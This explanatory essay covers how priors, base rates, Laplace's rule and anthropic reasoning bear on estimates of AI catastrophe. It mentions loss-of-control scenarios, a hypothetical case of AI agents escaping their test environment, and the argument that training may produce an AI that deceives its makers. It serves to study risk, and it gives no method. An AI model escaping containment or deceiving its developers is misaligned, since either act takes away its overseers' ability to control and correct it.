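# Prior probabilities of AI catastrophe: what the absence of past catastrophes shows, and why people continue to disagree

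## Priors, evidence and the dispute about AI catastrophe

A prior probability, or prior, is the probability a person gives a claim before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. Priors matter especially in the dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, because there are no past cases to count. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes the two broad routes to catastrophe that experts fear, in which people either use very powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it.

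Participants in the dispute often state their view as a single probability, called p(doom), and their estimates differ widely. Scribner reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, regards any figure as a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project in which doubters and worriers tried to work through their differences. The final median estimates were 0.12% among the doubters and 20% among the worriers.

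These people know the same history, and differences in intelligence don't explain their disagreement. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, notes that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position in some circles. After reading up on the arguments, he is still far too uncertain to argue for a position of his own. Some of the spread in estimates arises because people are giving probabilities of different events. Most of the rest comes from differences in priors and in how people weigh evidence.

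### What counts as a catastrophe

Extinction means that every human dies. Loss of control, or disempowerment, means that humans may survive, but AI systems determine the future and people cannot regain control. A lesser catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted pandemic that kills millions, leaves humanity able to recover. "Existential catastrophe" usually covers extinction and any permanent collapse or loss of control.

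Researchers draw that last boundary in different places. A widely used survey question asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in full in Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) counted either extinction or at least a million years with either world output below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million. If billions of people lived on in comfort under machines that they could never overrule, a survey respondent could reasonably count that as a catastrophe, but it would not meet Rosenberg and colleagues' definition.

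Commentators also quote estimates of one outcome as estimates of another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as giving a 10% to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Many disasters that leave survivors would fit that description. Yet Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) put his range beside a similar figure from Elon Musk and presented both as the chance that AI "wipes away our species".

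Dates get misreported in the same way. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10% "within the next decade". The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade", and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) changes it to "by 2030". If the danger were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean about 1% a year, while 10% by the end of 2030 would mean more than double that, about 2.4% a year.

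Differences in wording and time horizon can explain much apparent disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the doubters' median was 30% and the worriers' was 40%. But the gap between the groups remained on existential catastrophe by 2100, even though both used the same definition.

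### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule connects a prior to new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, one chance for and four against. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable that evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The posterior is the probability a person holds once the evidence is in. The rule, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states it, is:

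posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ana starts at odds of 1 to 999 that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, a probability of 0.1%, and Ben starts at 1 to 4, or 20%. Both learn of an incident in which AI agents escaped their test environment, and both judge such an incident twice as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. This likelihood ratio of 2 doubles each person's odds. Ana moves to 2 to 999, about 0.2%, and Ben moves to 2 to 4, about 33%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 33, even though they agree on the strength of the evidence.

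More evidence of the same strength, each piece independent of the others, gives the following:

| Pieces of evidence | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 80% |
| 8 | 20% | 98% |

Ana needs eight such pieces to reach Ben's starting probability, and by then Ben is nearly certain. His odds are about 250 times hers in every row, because each piece multiplies both their odds by the same amount. Their probabilities converge only when the evidence is strong enough to push both close to 100% or close to zero.

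In the example, Ana and Ben share a likelihood ratio, but people in real disputes often do not. One person takes an escape as an early step towards disaster. Another takes it as a sign that engineers find and fix such faults while they are still small, and gives it a likelihood ratio of 1 or less. The same news can then move their estimates in opposite directions.

Multiplication also explains why evidence cannot change a prior of exactly zero: zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. A prior of exactly one is just as fixed, because the claim's negation then has probability zero. Many philosophers therefore accept a norm called regularity, which requires a probability above zero for anything logically possible. The norm has critics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the case of a person who spreads her belief evenly over every possible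 bias of a coin. She gives probability zero to the coin's being exactly fair, yet her beliefs seem coherent. That difficulty arises in cases with infinitely many possibilities, so avoiding zero and one remains good practical advice for a yes-or-no question about AI. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is extreme, but it amounts to odds of 9,999 to 1, which sufficiently strong evidence could overturn. No evidence could change the mind of a survey respondent who literally means 0%, though most who write 0% are probably rounding.

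### Where a prior comes from

A prior is the probability someone assigns before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. If Ana held 0.02% ten years ago and moved to 0.1% as AI systems improved, then 0.1% is her posterior with respect to that decade's evidence and her prior with respect to tomorrow's news. One person's prior may likewise be another's posterior. The doubters in the 2023 project started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worriers started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as with the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both starting points already incorporate a great deal of evidence, which creates a risk of counting it twice. If Ana reached 0.1% because no earlier technology destroyed civilisation, she should not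 lower her figure again when reminded of that fact.

Philosophers use the term "problem of the priors" for the question of which starting points are reasonable. Subjective Bayesians accept any internally consistent prior. Most people want more guidance, and they usually look for it in past frequencies, even-handedness or simplicity.

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, and the set of cases treated as comparable is the reference class. An insurer, for example, prices a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, it is hard to say which cases are comparable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject all the candidates (animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, accidents with mass deaths), arguing that none shows whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether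 people would lose control of it. The lack of a base rate seems to increase disagreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found more disagreement about dangers without historical precedent, such as misaligned AI, than about dangers with a record, such as cybercrime.

Some people go further. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records speakers who hold that a valid probability requires prior occurrences and known mechanisms, so nobody can validly assign one to AI doom. This rule would exclude an estimate of 0.1% as well as one of 50%, and it doesn't help a government decide whether to act. Giving up on frequencies may not avoid the difficulty either. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival accounts of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief,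 either face a version of the same problem or leave it unclear why probability should guide decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that such estimates are too weakly grounded to justify costly public policy, and they accept forecasting as an academic exercise.

When there are no frequencies to go on, a person can give equal weight to each possibility, a rule known as the principle of indifference. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with a square whose side is somewhere between 1 and 4 centimetres. Equal weight over lengths gives a one-in-three chance that the side is under 2 centimetres, while equal weight over areas gives a one-in-five chance.

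The same thing happens with AI. Suppose somebody knows only that the yearly chance of catastrophe lies between 0.01% and 10%. If she spreads her belief evenly over that range, she is 90% confident that the chance exceeds 1%. If she spreads it evenly over orders of magnitude, her confidence falls to about 33%. Statisticians have reasons to prefer the second method for quantities of unknown scale, but she still has to choose where the range begins. Starting it at 0.0001% instead lowers her confidence to 20%.

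Arguments about the goals of future AI face this problem. One well-known argument is that training is more likely to produce a deceptive AI because many more possible goals would lead an AI to deceive its makers than would not. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects this inference entirely. *counting arguments in ai safety* agrees that nobody can coherently apply a uniform prior over goals, but accepts that ignorance about those goals is at least a reason for uncertainty, which seems fairer.

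The rule of indifference also hides how little a person knows. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared an urn holding five white and five black balls with an urn holding ten white and black balls in an unknown mixture. The rule gives a 50% chance of drawing white from either urn, even though only the first urn's mixture is known. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from CSET at Georgetown University, proposes a remedy in which policymakers separately assess the strength of the evidence for and against an outcome.

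The remaining option is to favor simpler hypotheses. Solomonoff prediction makes this precise by treating each hypothesis as a computer program and roughly halving its weight for every extra bit of length. But a program's length depends on the programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that a string of only zeros is simpler than a string of zeros followed by ones in a natural-looking language, but more complex in a suitably odd one. If each zero stands for a year without an AI catastrophe, whether to expect another such year depends on the choice of language.

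*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that the choice matters only for short sequences, and that one can lengthen any sequence by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of it. This is a good answer where that knowledge bears closely on the question. In the AI dispute, however, people disagree about what existing knowledge implies, and even a difference of eight bits, the space a computer uses to store one typed letter, shifts the odds by a factor of 256, which is roughly the gap between Ana's odds and Ben's.

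### Three absences

Since none of these methods fixes a prior, much depends on what people can learn from the record, which consists largely of things that have not happened. No technology has ended civilisation, no AI system has caused a catastrophe, and astronomers have found no trace of alien machine intelligence.

The absence of a catastrophe is evidence, just as a catastrophe would be, and its likelihood ratio depends on how probable a catastrophe by now would have been if AI were dangerous. Suppose that if AI were as dangerous as Ben fears, there would still have been a 90% chance of no catastrophe by now, and that if AI were harmless, there would certainly have been none. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9, and Ben's probability that AI is dangerous falls from 20% to about 18%. If the 90% were instead 1%, his probability would fall to about 0.25%.

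Optimists often point out that civilisation has survived every earlier technology, which is the longest record available. The L.A. Times reports their examples, including nuclear power and the Y2K computer bug, and their explanation that people adjust and fix problems as they arise. The absence of past catastrophes could show that inventions seldom destroy the societies that make them, but it is evidence about AI only to the extent that AI resembles those inventions. The record is also flawed as evidence because a technology that had killed everyone would have left nobody to record it.

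The absence of an AI catastrophe is evidence about the right technology, and a disaster that killed a million people would have left plenty of people alive to observe it. But the record is short and comes from systems less capable than the ones people fear. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged the systems of its day incapable of causing humanity to lose control. People who expect danger only above some higher level of capability also expected no catastrophe so far, so for them the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

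Astronomers have seen no sign of other civilisations. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recalls a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. If civilisations commonly arise, perhaps few of them survive it. But AI is a poor explanation for the lack of visible civilisations, because a machine intelligence that destroyed its makers could then spread between the stars, where astronomers might see it. The lack of visible civilisations fits more easily with the view that civilisations are rare to begin with, or that something other than AI ends them.

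## How much a run of quiet years can show

People who warn of a disaster are often told that it would have happened by now if it were going to happen. Geer (2015), who works on computer security, imagined a member of the public saying this to those who predict a "Digital Pearl Harbor": "if it was all that likely it would have happened by now". On this view, each further day without an attack also makes it more likely that one will never come. Days without a disaster are some evidence that it is unlikely, provided it could have struck on those days. How much they should reassure someone depends heavily on what that person believed at the start.

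### Laplace's rule

The simplest model gives a catastrophe the same chance of happening every year. This chance is the hazard rate, h, and its value is unknown. The chance of n quiet years in a row, meaning years in which the catastrophe does not happen, is (1 − h)^n. A high h makes a long quiet run improbable, so a quiet run shifts belief towards low values of h. (This sets aside whether survival itself biases the count.)

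To get a figure out of the model, one needs a prior over h. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a uniform prior, on which h is as likely to lie between 50% and 51% as between zero and 1%. Weighting each value of h by the chance it gave to n quiet years, and then averaging, gives the chance of a catastrophe next year:

∫ h(1 − h)^n dh ÷ ∫ (1 − h)^n dh = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. After 70 quiet years, the formula gives 1/72, or about 1.4%. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a catastrophe and one without.

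Laplace illustrated the rule of succession with the sunrise. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, recounts that Laplace took 5,000 years of recorded history, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again. Critics have mocked the figure ever since, usually leaving out his next sentence, which says the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. The rule applies to someone who knows only the count, and hardly anyone in the AI dispute is in that position.

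To find the chance that a longer period will be quiet, multiply the chances of successive quiet years; most of the terms cancel. After n quiet years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad used an equivalent result about balls drawn from an urn to show how weakly a short record supports a sweeping claim. By his formula, 70 quiet years give only a 7% chance that the first thousand years, counting those 70, will all be quiet.

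### When to start counting

It is hard to say what n is for AI. Historians usually date the field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which makes 70 quiet years by 2026. The formula then gives a 12% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years (10/81). Someone who thinks only systems since ChatGPT, released in late 2022, could do serious harm will count four quiet years and get 67% (10/15). Both calculations are correct and assume the same history. They differ only in the year from which quiet years are counted.

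The estimate also depends on the unit of time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) uses the example of a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If a seismologist treats the decade as a single trial, Laplace's rule gives a two-in-three chance that the next decade will also be quiet. If she treats it as ten yearly trials, the chance drops to 11/21, about 52%. The results differ because the two methods start from different priors. A uniform prior over the chance of an earthquake per decade gives the first decade a one-in-two chance of being quiet, while a uniform prior over the chance per year gives it a one-in-eleven chance.

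Sevilla and Erdil remove the inconsistency by treating time as continuous. Under their rule, after T years with no event, the chance of none in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T), whatever the unit of time. This barely changes the estimates for AI. The chance of at least one event in the next ten years becomes 12.5% after 70 quiet years and 71% after four. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule, like Laplace's, gives poor guidance when the record is short and there is reason to expect a long wait.

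The problem is the uniform prior, which gives a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year and 91% within the first ten. Nobody at Dartmouth thought AI was as likely as not to end civilisation by 1957. When the count is short, the 67% mostly reflects this prior.

### Choosing a better prior

Statisticians often replace the uniform prior with a member of a wider family, the beta distributions. A beta prior has two parameters, a and b, and acts like a memory of a catastrophes in a + b imaginary years. After n real quiet years, the chance of a catastrophe in the next one is

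a/(a + b + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where a and b both equal 1. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people who claim to know nothing, sets both to one half. After 70 quiet years it gives 0.7%, half of Laplace's figure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that shrinking both parameters further can bring the estimate as close to zero as one likes. The choice among such priors hardly matters in many applications, but it can decide the answer when the event has never happened. Winkler and colleagues conclude that these priors are not really uninformative and that people should put what they know into the prior.

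Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out a way to do this. His question was when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and as cheaply. He treated each year since 1956 as a failed attempt. The most important input is the first-trial probability, 1/N, the chance of success that one would have given to the first year. The other, v, is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. After n failures the chance for the next year is

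1/(N + n/v)

This is the beta formula with a equal to v and a + b equal to vN. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of failure follow. The estimate falls to 1/600 if v is 0.1, but only to 1/105 if v is 10. Davidson found both results unreasonable and preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1. At v = 1, the estimate falls to 1/150.

He estimated the first-trial probability from four reference classes. He found ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build the most informative, and they suggested a probability between 1/3000 and 1/50, with 1/300 as a conservative estimate. Mathematicians resolve about one in 170 famous conjectures each year, which is a better-documented figure but for a less similar kind of problem. Inventions that transformed work and society suggested a ceiling of 1/130, and the number of transformative technologies now under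 development suggested a ceiling of about 1/100. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 with a central value of 1/300, and called all the arguments behind these figures fairly weak.

With that central value, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 came out at 4%, against 20% under Laplace's rule. The method deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI has come, so by 2026 it is more useful as a lesson in priors than as a forecast. For catastrophes the first-trial probability is harder to choose, because technologies that ended civilisation form an empty class. Borrowing 1/300 purely as an illustration, with v = 1, gives these chances of a catastrophe in the next ten years:

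| Start of the count | Quiet years | Uniform prior | First-year chance of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 67% | 3.2% |
| Affordable brain-scale computing, 2000 | 26 | 27% | 3.0% |
| Dartmouth, 1956 | 70 | 12% | 2.6% |
| First attempts to formalise thought, 1650 | 376 | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Early societies, 5000 BC | 7,025 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

If the starting probability is low, it makes little difference whether one counts from 1956 or 2022. Only very early start dates still matter, and Davidson argues that an ancient year should not count as a full trial because technology changed far more slowly then. When he weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 were equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years.

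The same adjustment can make the near future look more dangerous. If the relevant trials are increases in the computing power used for AI, rather than years, the coming decade may contain many more trials than a typical past decade did. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15% when he counted this way.

The right-hand column also shows that the quiet years lower an already low estimate only a little. Seventy of them reduce a yearly chance of 1/300 to 1/370. Davidson concluded that a very low estimate for AGI also had to come mainly from the belief, held before research began, that the task would take centuries. Likewise, people who put the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at one in ten thousand cannot have got that figure from the 70 quiet years alone.

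### What a quiet record can rule out

A different approach uses no prior and instead identifies the hazard rates that the record makes implausible. If the chance of catastrophe each year is h, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − h)^n, and a run that long would be surprising if this were less than 5%. Solving for h gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Doctors use it to limit their estimates of the risk of complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths in a series of operations, and gave it for samples of more than 30.

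Seventy years without a catastrophe put the upper limit on the annual risk of catastrophe at about 4%. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe within 25 years would be 64%, so the record is consistent with a very dangerous world. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 quiet years, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000.

The limit is a poor estimate of the risk, however. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new contrast agent (a substance radiologists inject to make scans clearer) that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 1.8%, though the old agent's known risk was only 0.15%. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the estimated risk for the next patient is 0.022%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a related problem in drug regulation, where the rule can make side effects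 that never appeared in trials look more frequent than they are.

Treating the rule of three's upper limit as a cautious estimate can make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Bayes' rule gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder with the upper limit as the test's false-positive rate, and a 5.3% chance with the best estimate of that rate, which was lower.

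It is more informative to compare specific hazard rates, using the likelihood ratios from the previous section:

| Quiet years | Chance if h = 0.1% | Chance if h = 1% | Chance if h = 10% | 0.1% favoured over 1% by | 0.1% favoured over 10% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.6% | 96% | 66% | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 35% | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 70 | 93% | 49% | 0.06% | 1.9 | about 1,500 |

Ten quiet years favour an annual hazard of 0.1% over one of 10% by a factor of only 2.8, and over one of 1% by about 1.1. Seventy quiet years would almost rule out a constant hazard of 10%, but would favour 0.1% over 1% by a factor of slightly less than two, even though the chance of catastrophe over a century is about 10% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher.

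Engineers face the same limit when they try to show that a computer system is safe. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much testing it would take to show that software is this reliable. With a flat prior over the failure rate, a program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for as long again. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, a program would therefore first have to run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

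Strong prior confidence solves the problem only by assuming most of the conclusion. In one example, a program has passed 1,000 hours of testing and an assessor wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. She must have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test raises her estimate by only four percentage points.

Experience with earlier products can justify some of that confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that it helps only if the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of resemblance for software. Software also tends to fail on particular, unforeseen combinations of events rather than under steadily rising stress, so engineers cannot simply test it under harsher conditions and allow a safety margin. The American Bell system's telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until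 a large outage in January 1990.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) returned to the subject and found that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, so doubts about whether the tests were trustworthy had become more important. It also corrected readers who thought the earlier work had set a fixed numerical limit, since what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence. AI is a hard case by these standards because its quiet years came from a series of changing systems.

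### If the danger begins at a threshold

A constant hazard rate implies that AI was as dangerous in 1960 as in 2026, which few people on either side believe. A comment on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises this objection to using the rule for AI forecasts, since improving technology presumably makes AGI more likely over time.

In a threshold model, the danger is near zero until AI passes some level of capability, and high afterward. Before the threshold, a quiet year is equally probable whether the later danger is high or low, so its likelihood ratio is one, and even 70 such years give no evidence about the later danger. Similarly, nobody could have learned how often aeroplanes crash from the years before the first powered flight. Davidson includes this idea in his method as the "regime start-time", a date before which failures reveal very little about what follows.

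Most people should give some weight to both models. Suppose four people all put the chance of a catastrophe in the coming decade at 33% before they consider the quiet record. On their constant-hazard model, the yearly rate is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, which averages out at 33% over a decade. On their threshold model, AI is only now reaching the dangerous level, and the chance for the coming decade is also 33%. The four differ only in how much weight they give to each model:

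| Weight on the constant-hazard model | Before the record | After 10 quiet years | After 70 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 18% | 1% |
| 90% | 33% | 20% | 7% |
| 50% | 33% | 27% | 23% |
| 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Ten quiet years had a 67% chance under the constant-hazard model and were certain under the threshold model. After seeing such a run, the person who splits her belief evenly between the two models lowers her weight on the constant-hazard model from 50% to 40%. Under that model, the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade falls from 33% to 18%, while under the threshold model it is 33%. Her overall estimate is therefore 0.4 × 18% + 0.6 × 33%, or about 27%.

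Quiet years should therefore greatly reassure someone who feared a high and constant hazard, but hardly affect someone who expects danger only from future systems. They also make the threshold model more probable, because quiet years are more likely under that model. Even the person who gave it only a 10% chance of being right ends up with a risk estimate of 7% after 70 quiet years, and nearly all of that remaining risk comes from the threshold model. Davidson used the same procedure in his fullest analysis. He gave initial weights to several models, including one in which AGI is impossible, and adjusted them according to how well each had predicted the absence of AGI.

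One objection is that people can always move the threshold for danger. Someone who puts it just beyond the latest system will never have to count a quiet year against the theory. This is a fair objection to people who won't say where the threshold lies. People who name a level, or give probabilities for several, will have to count quiet years against the theory once AI passes one of those levels.

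Suppose a person considers three possibilities equally likely: AI crossed the threshold four years ago and has since carried a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, the threshold is still ahead, or there is no threshold. After four quiet years, the probability of the first falls from 33% to 25%, and the probability of each of the others rises to 38%. She should think it a little more likely that AI is harmless, and also a little more likely that the danger is still to come.

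### Conservation of expected evidence

Whatever model people use, they cannot treat every outcome as support for their view. The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the relevant law *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If H is a claim and E a possible event, then

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

A person's current probability of AI catastrophe must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after seeing whether an alarming event occurs, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. So if the event would raise her estimate, its absence must lower it.

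How far a person's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe should fall after a year without a serious incident depends on how strongly they expected one. Suppose Ben puts the risk at 20% and would raise it to 30% if a serious incident occurred this year. If he gave such an incident a 10% chance, a year without one should lower his estimate to 18.9%. If he gave it a 50% chance, the same year should lower his estimate to 10%. People who confidently predicted a disaster by a date that has now passed should therefore lower their estimates more than people who only thought one possible.

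Yudkowsky's illustration comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described their accusers' reasoning. The accusers treated an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they treated a good life as proof too, because they said witches pretend to be virtuous. A worrier makes the same mistake about AI if he takes every incident as a warning and every quiet year as a sign that the systems are hiding something. An optimist also makes it if she is reassured both by quiet years and by incidents, because engineers caught the fault in time. If a fault caught in time lowers her estimate of the risk, a year without one should raise it.

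The law also limits how far someone can discount the quiet years because she expects catastrophe only after AI reaches some threshold. She need not lower her estimate when no catastrophe happens before then. But if a smaller incident would have raised her estimate, the absence of one must lower it. And if she expects her estimate to be higher, on average, once AI reaches the threshold, she should raise it to that level now.

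## Whether survivors can learn from their own survival

If humanity had died out in 1962, nobody would be alive to notice. Some researchers conclude that people should learn little or nothing from having survived, since nobody could have observed anything else. This would be an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes would have left nobody to observe them. If these researchers are right, 70 years without a catastrophe offer even less reassurance about extinction than the modest amount they offer about other catastrophes.

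### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, put the argument into a simple model. In some past period, a disaster such as a giant volcanic eruption had a chance P of happening, and if it happened, humanity had a chance Q of surviving it. Nobody today can be living in a world where the disaster killed everyone. Given that people exist now, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the disaster happened at

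PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

When a disaster could have been fatal, the share of surviving worlds with one in their past is lower than its true probability. Suppose an eruption has a 50% chance of happening (P) and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it (Q). Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, 5 have an eruption that humanity survives, and 45 end up empty. Only 5 of the 55 inhabited worlds, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that estimates based on the historical record would be too low by that factor. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They held that estimates based on history deserve "no confidence" for events certain to kill everyone.

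They called the region of histories that nobody could observe the anthropic shadow. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning from the fact that one exists as an observer, not to the AI company.) They expected it to distort estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares, so far as those estimates rely on traces found on Earth. For example, geologists will never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, because nobody would be alive to find it. Evidence from elsewhere is less prone to this distortion. Astronomers can estimate the danger from passing black holes by studying the rest of the galaxy, which doesn't depend on what has happened on Earth.

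*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applied an earlier version of the model to the impact 65 million years ago that is the leading explanation for the extinction of the dinosaurs. Only a narrow range of possible impactors would have caused the kind of mass extinction that led to humans, so people were bound to find an impactor from that range in their past.

### Particle accelerators and the age of the Earth

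The problem had already come up in physics, when some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might destroy the Earth. It might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. It might also set off vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads at the speed of light. The standard reassurance, which Piet Hut and Martin Rees gave in 1983, is that cosmic rays have caused more violent collisions for billions of years, and the Earth and Moon are still here. Ćirković and colleagues replied that the Earth's survival should reassure nobody, because the Earth would have to be here for anyone to make the argument.

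Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that could not be biased by our own survival. For black holes and strangelets, they could point to other planets and stars. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in 4.6 billion years, and many visible stars are more than twice that old. Vacuum decay needed a different argument because it would arrive at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming.

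Their solution used the Earth's formation date. If vacuum decay were frequent, it would destroy most regions of space early on, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. Let τ be the average time before such a catastrophe strikes a given region. The chance that the region survives to time t is e^(−t/τ). Multiplying the number of habitable planets that formed at each date by this chance gives the distribution of formation dates that observers should expect to find. The unknown time that life takes to evolve drops out of the calculation. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late enough to rule out a τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

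Sterilising catastrophes therefore strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. Brookhaven's safety report estimated that nature produces the relevant collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do. If so, the risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion per year.

### A bound on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how high the risk from all natural causes together could be, including causes nobody has thought of. As with the rule of three, they looked for constant hazard rates that the record makes implausible. At a yearly rate of one in 14,000, humans would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting the 200,000 years that they have lasted. At one in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten. Longer records give tighter limits:

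| Start of the record | Years survived | Upper limit with modest confidence | Upper limit with near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The shadow might undermine these figures. If a species needs a long time to develop language and science, any species able to date its own fossils will find a long record behind it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several versions of this worry. In one, humans have the same small chance each year of becoming scientific observers. The shadow then weakens the limits by less than a factor of two, however long it usually takes to become observers. This is because, if extinction normally came within 1,000 years, the few species that became observers would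 have done so unusually fast and would see a short record.

The effect becomes severe only if becoming an observer takes a fixed time, with almost no chance of an early start. On their analysis, if it always takes 200,000 years, observers can learn nothing from having lasted that long. They found such a fixed time implausible. If extinctions occurred once every 10,000 years on average, a species would have about a one in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Someone who accepts luck on that scale can hardly rule out an early start. Archaeology also suggests the timing was flexible, since art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

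They also checked the limits against species whose fate did not affect whether anyone would be around to do science. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and the highest extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 per million species-years. Both are consistent with the limits drawn from the 200,000-year record of modern humans.

### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argued that all these corrections are unnecessary. His example is close to the original model. One person lives in each generation until extinction. Before each generation there is a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and life has a chance Q of surviving each eruption. Jack is the nth person, where n is large. He knows Q and can tell from the rocks how often eruptions have happened, but he does not know P. Thomas thinks Jack should expect P to be close to the frequency he finds,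 just as he would estimate a coin's chance of landing heads from many flips, whereas on the shadow view he should expect P to be higher.

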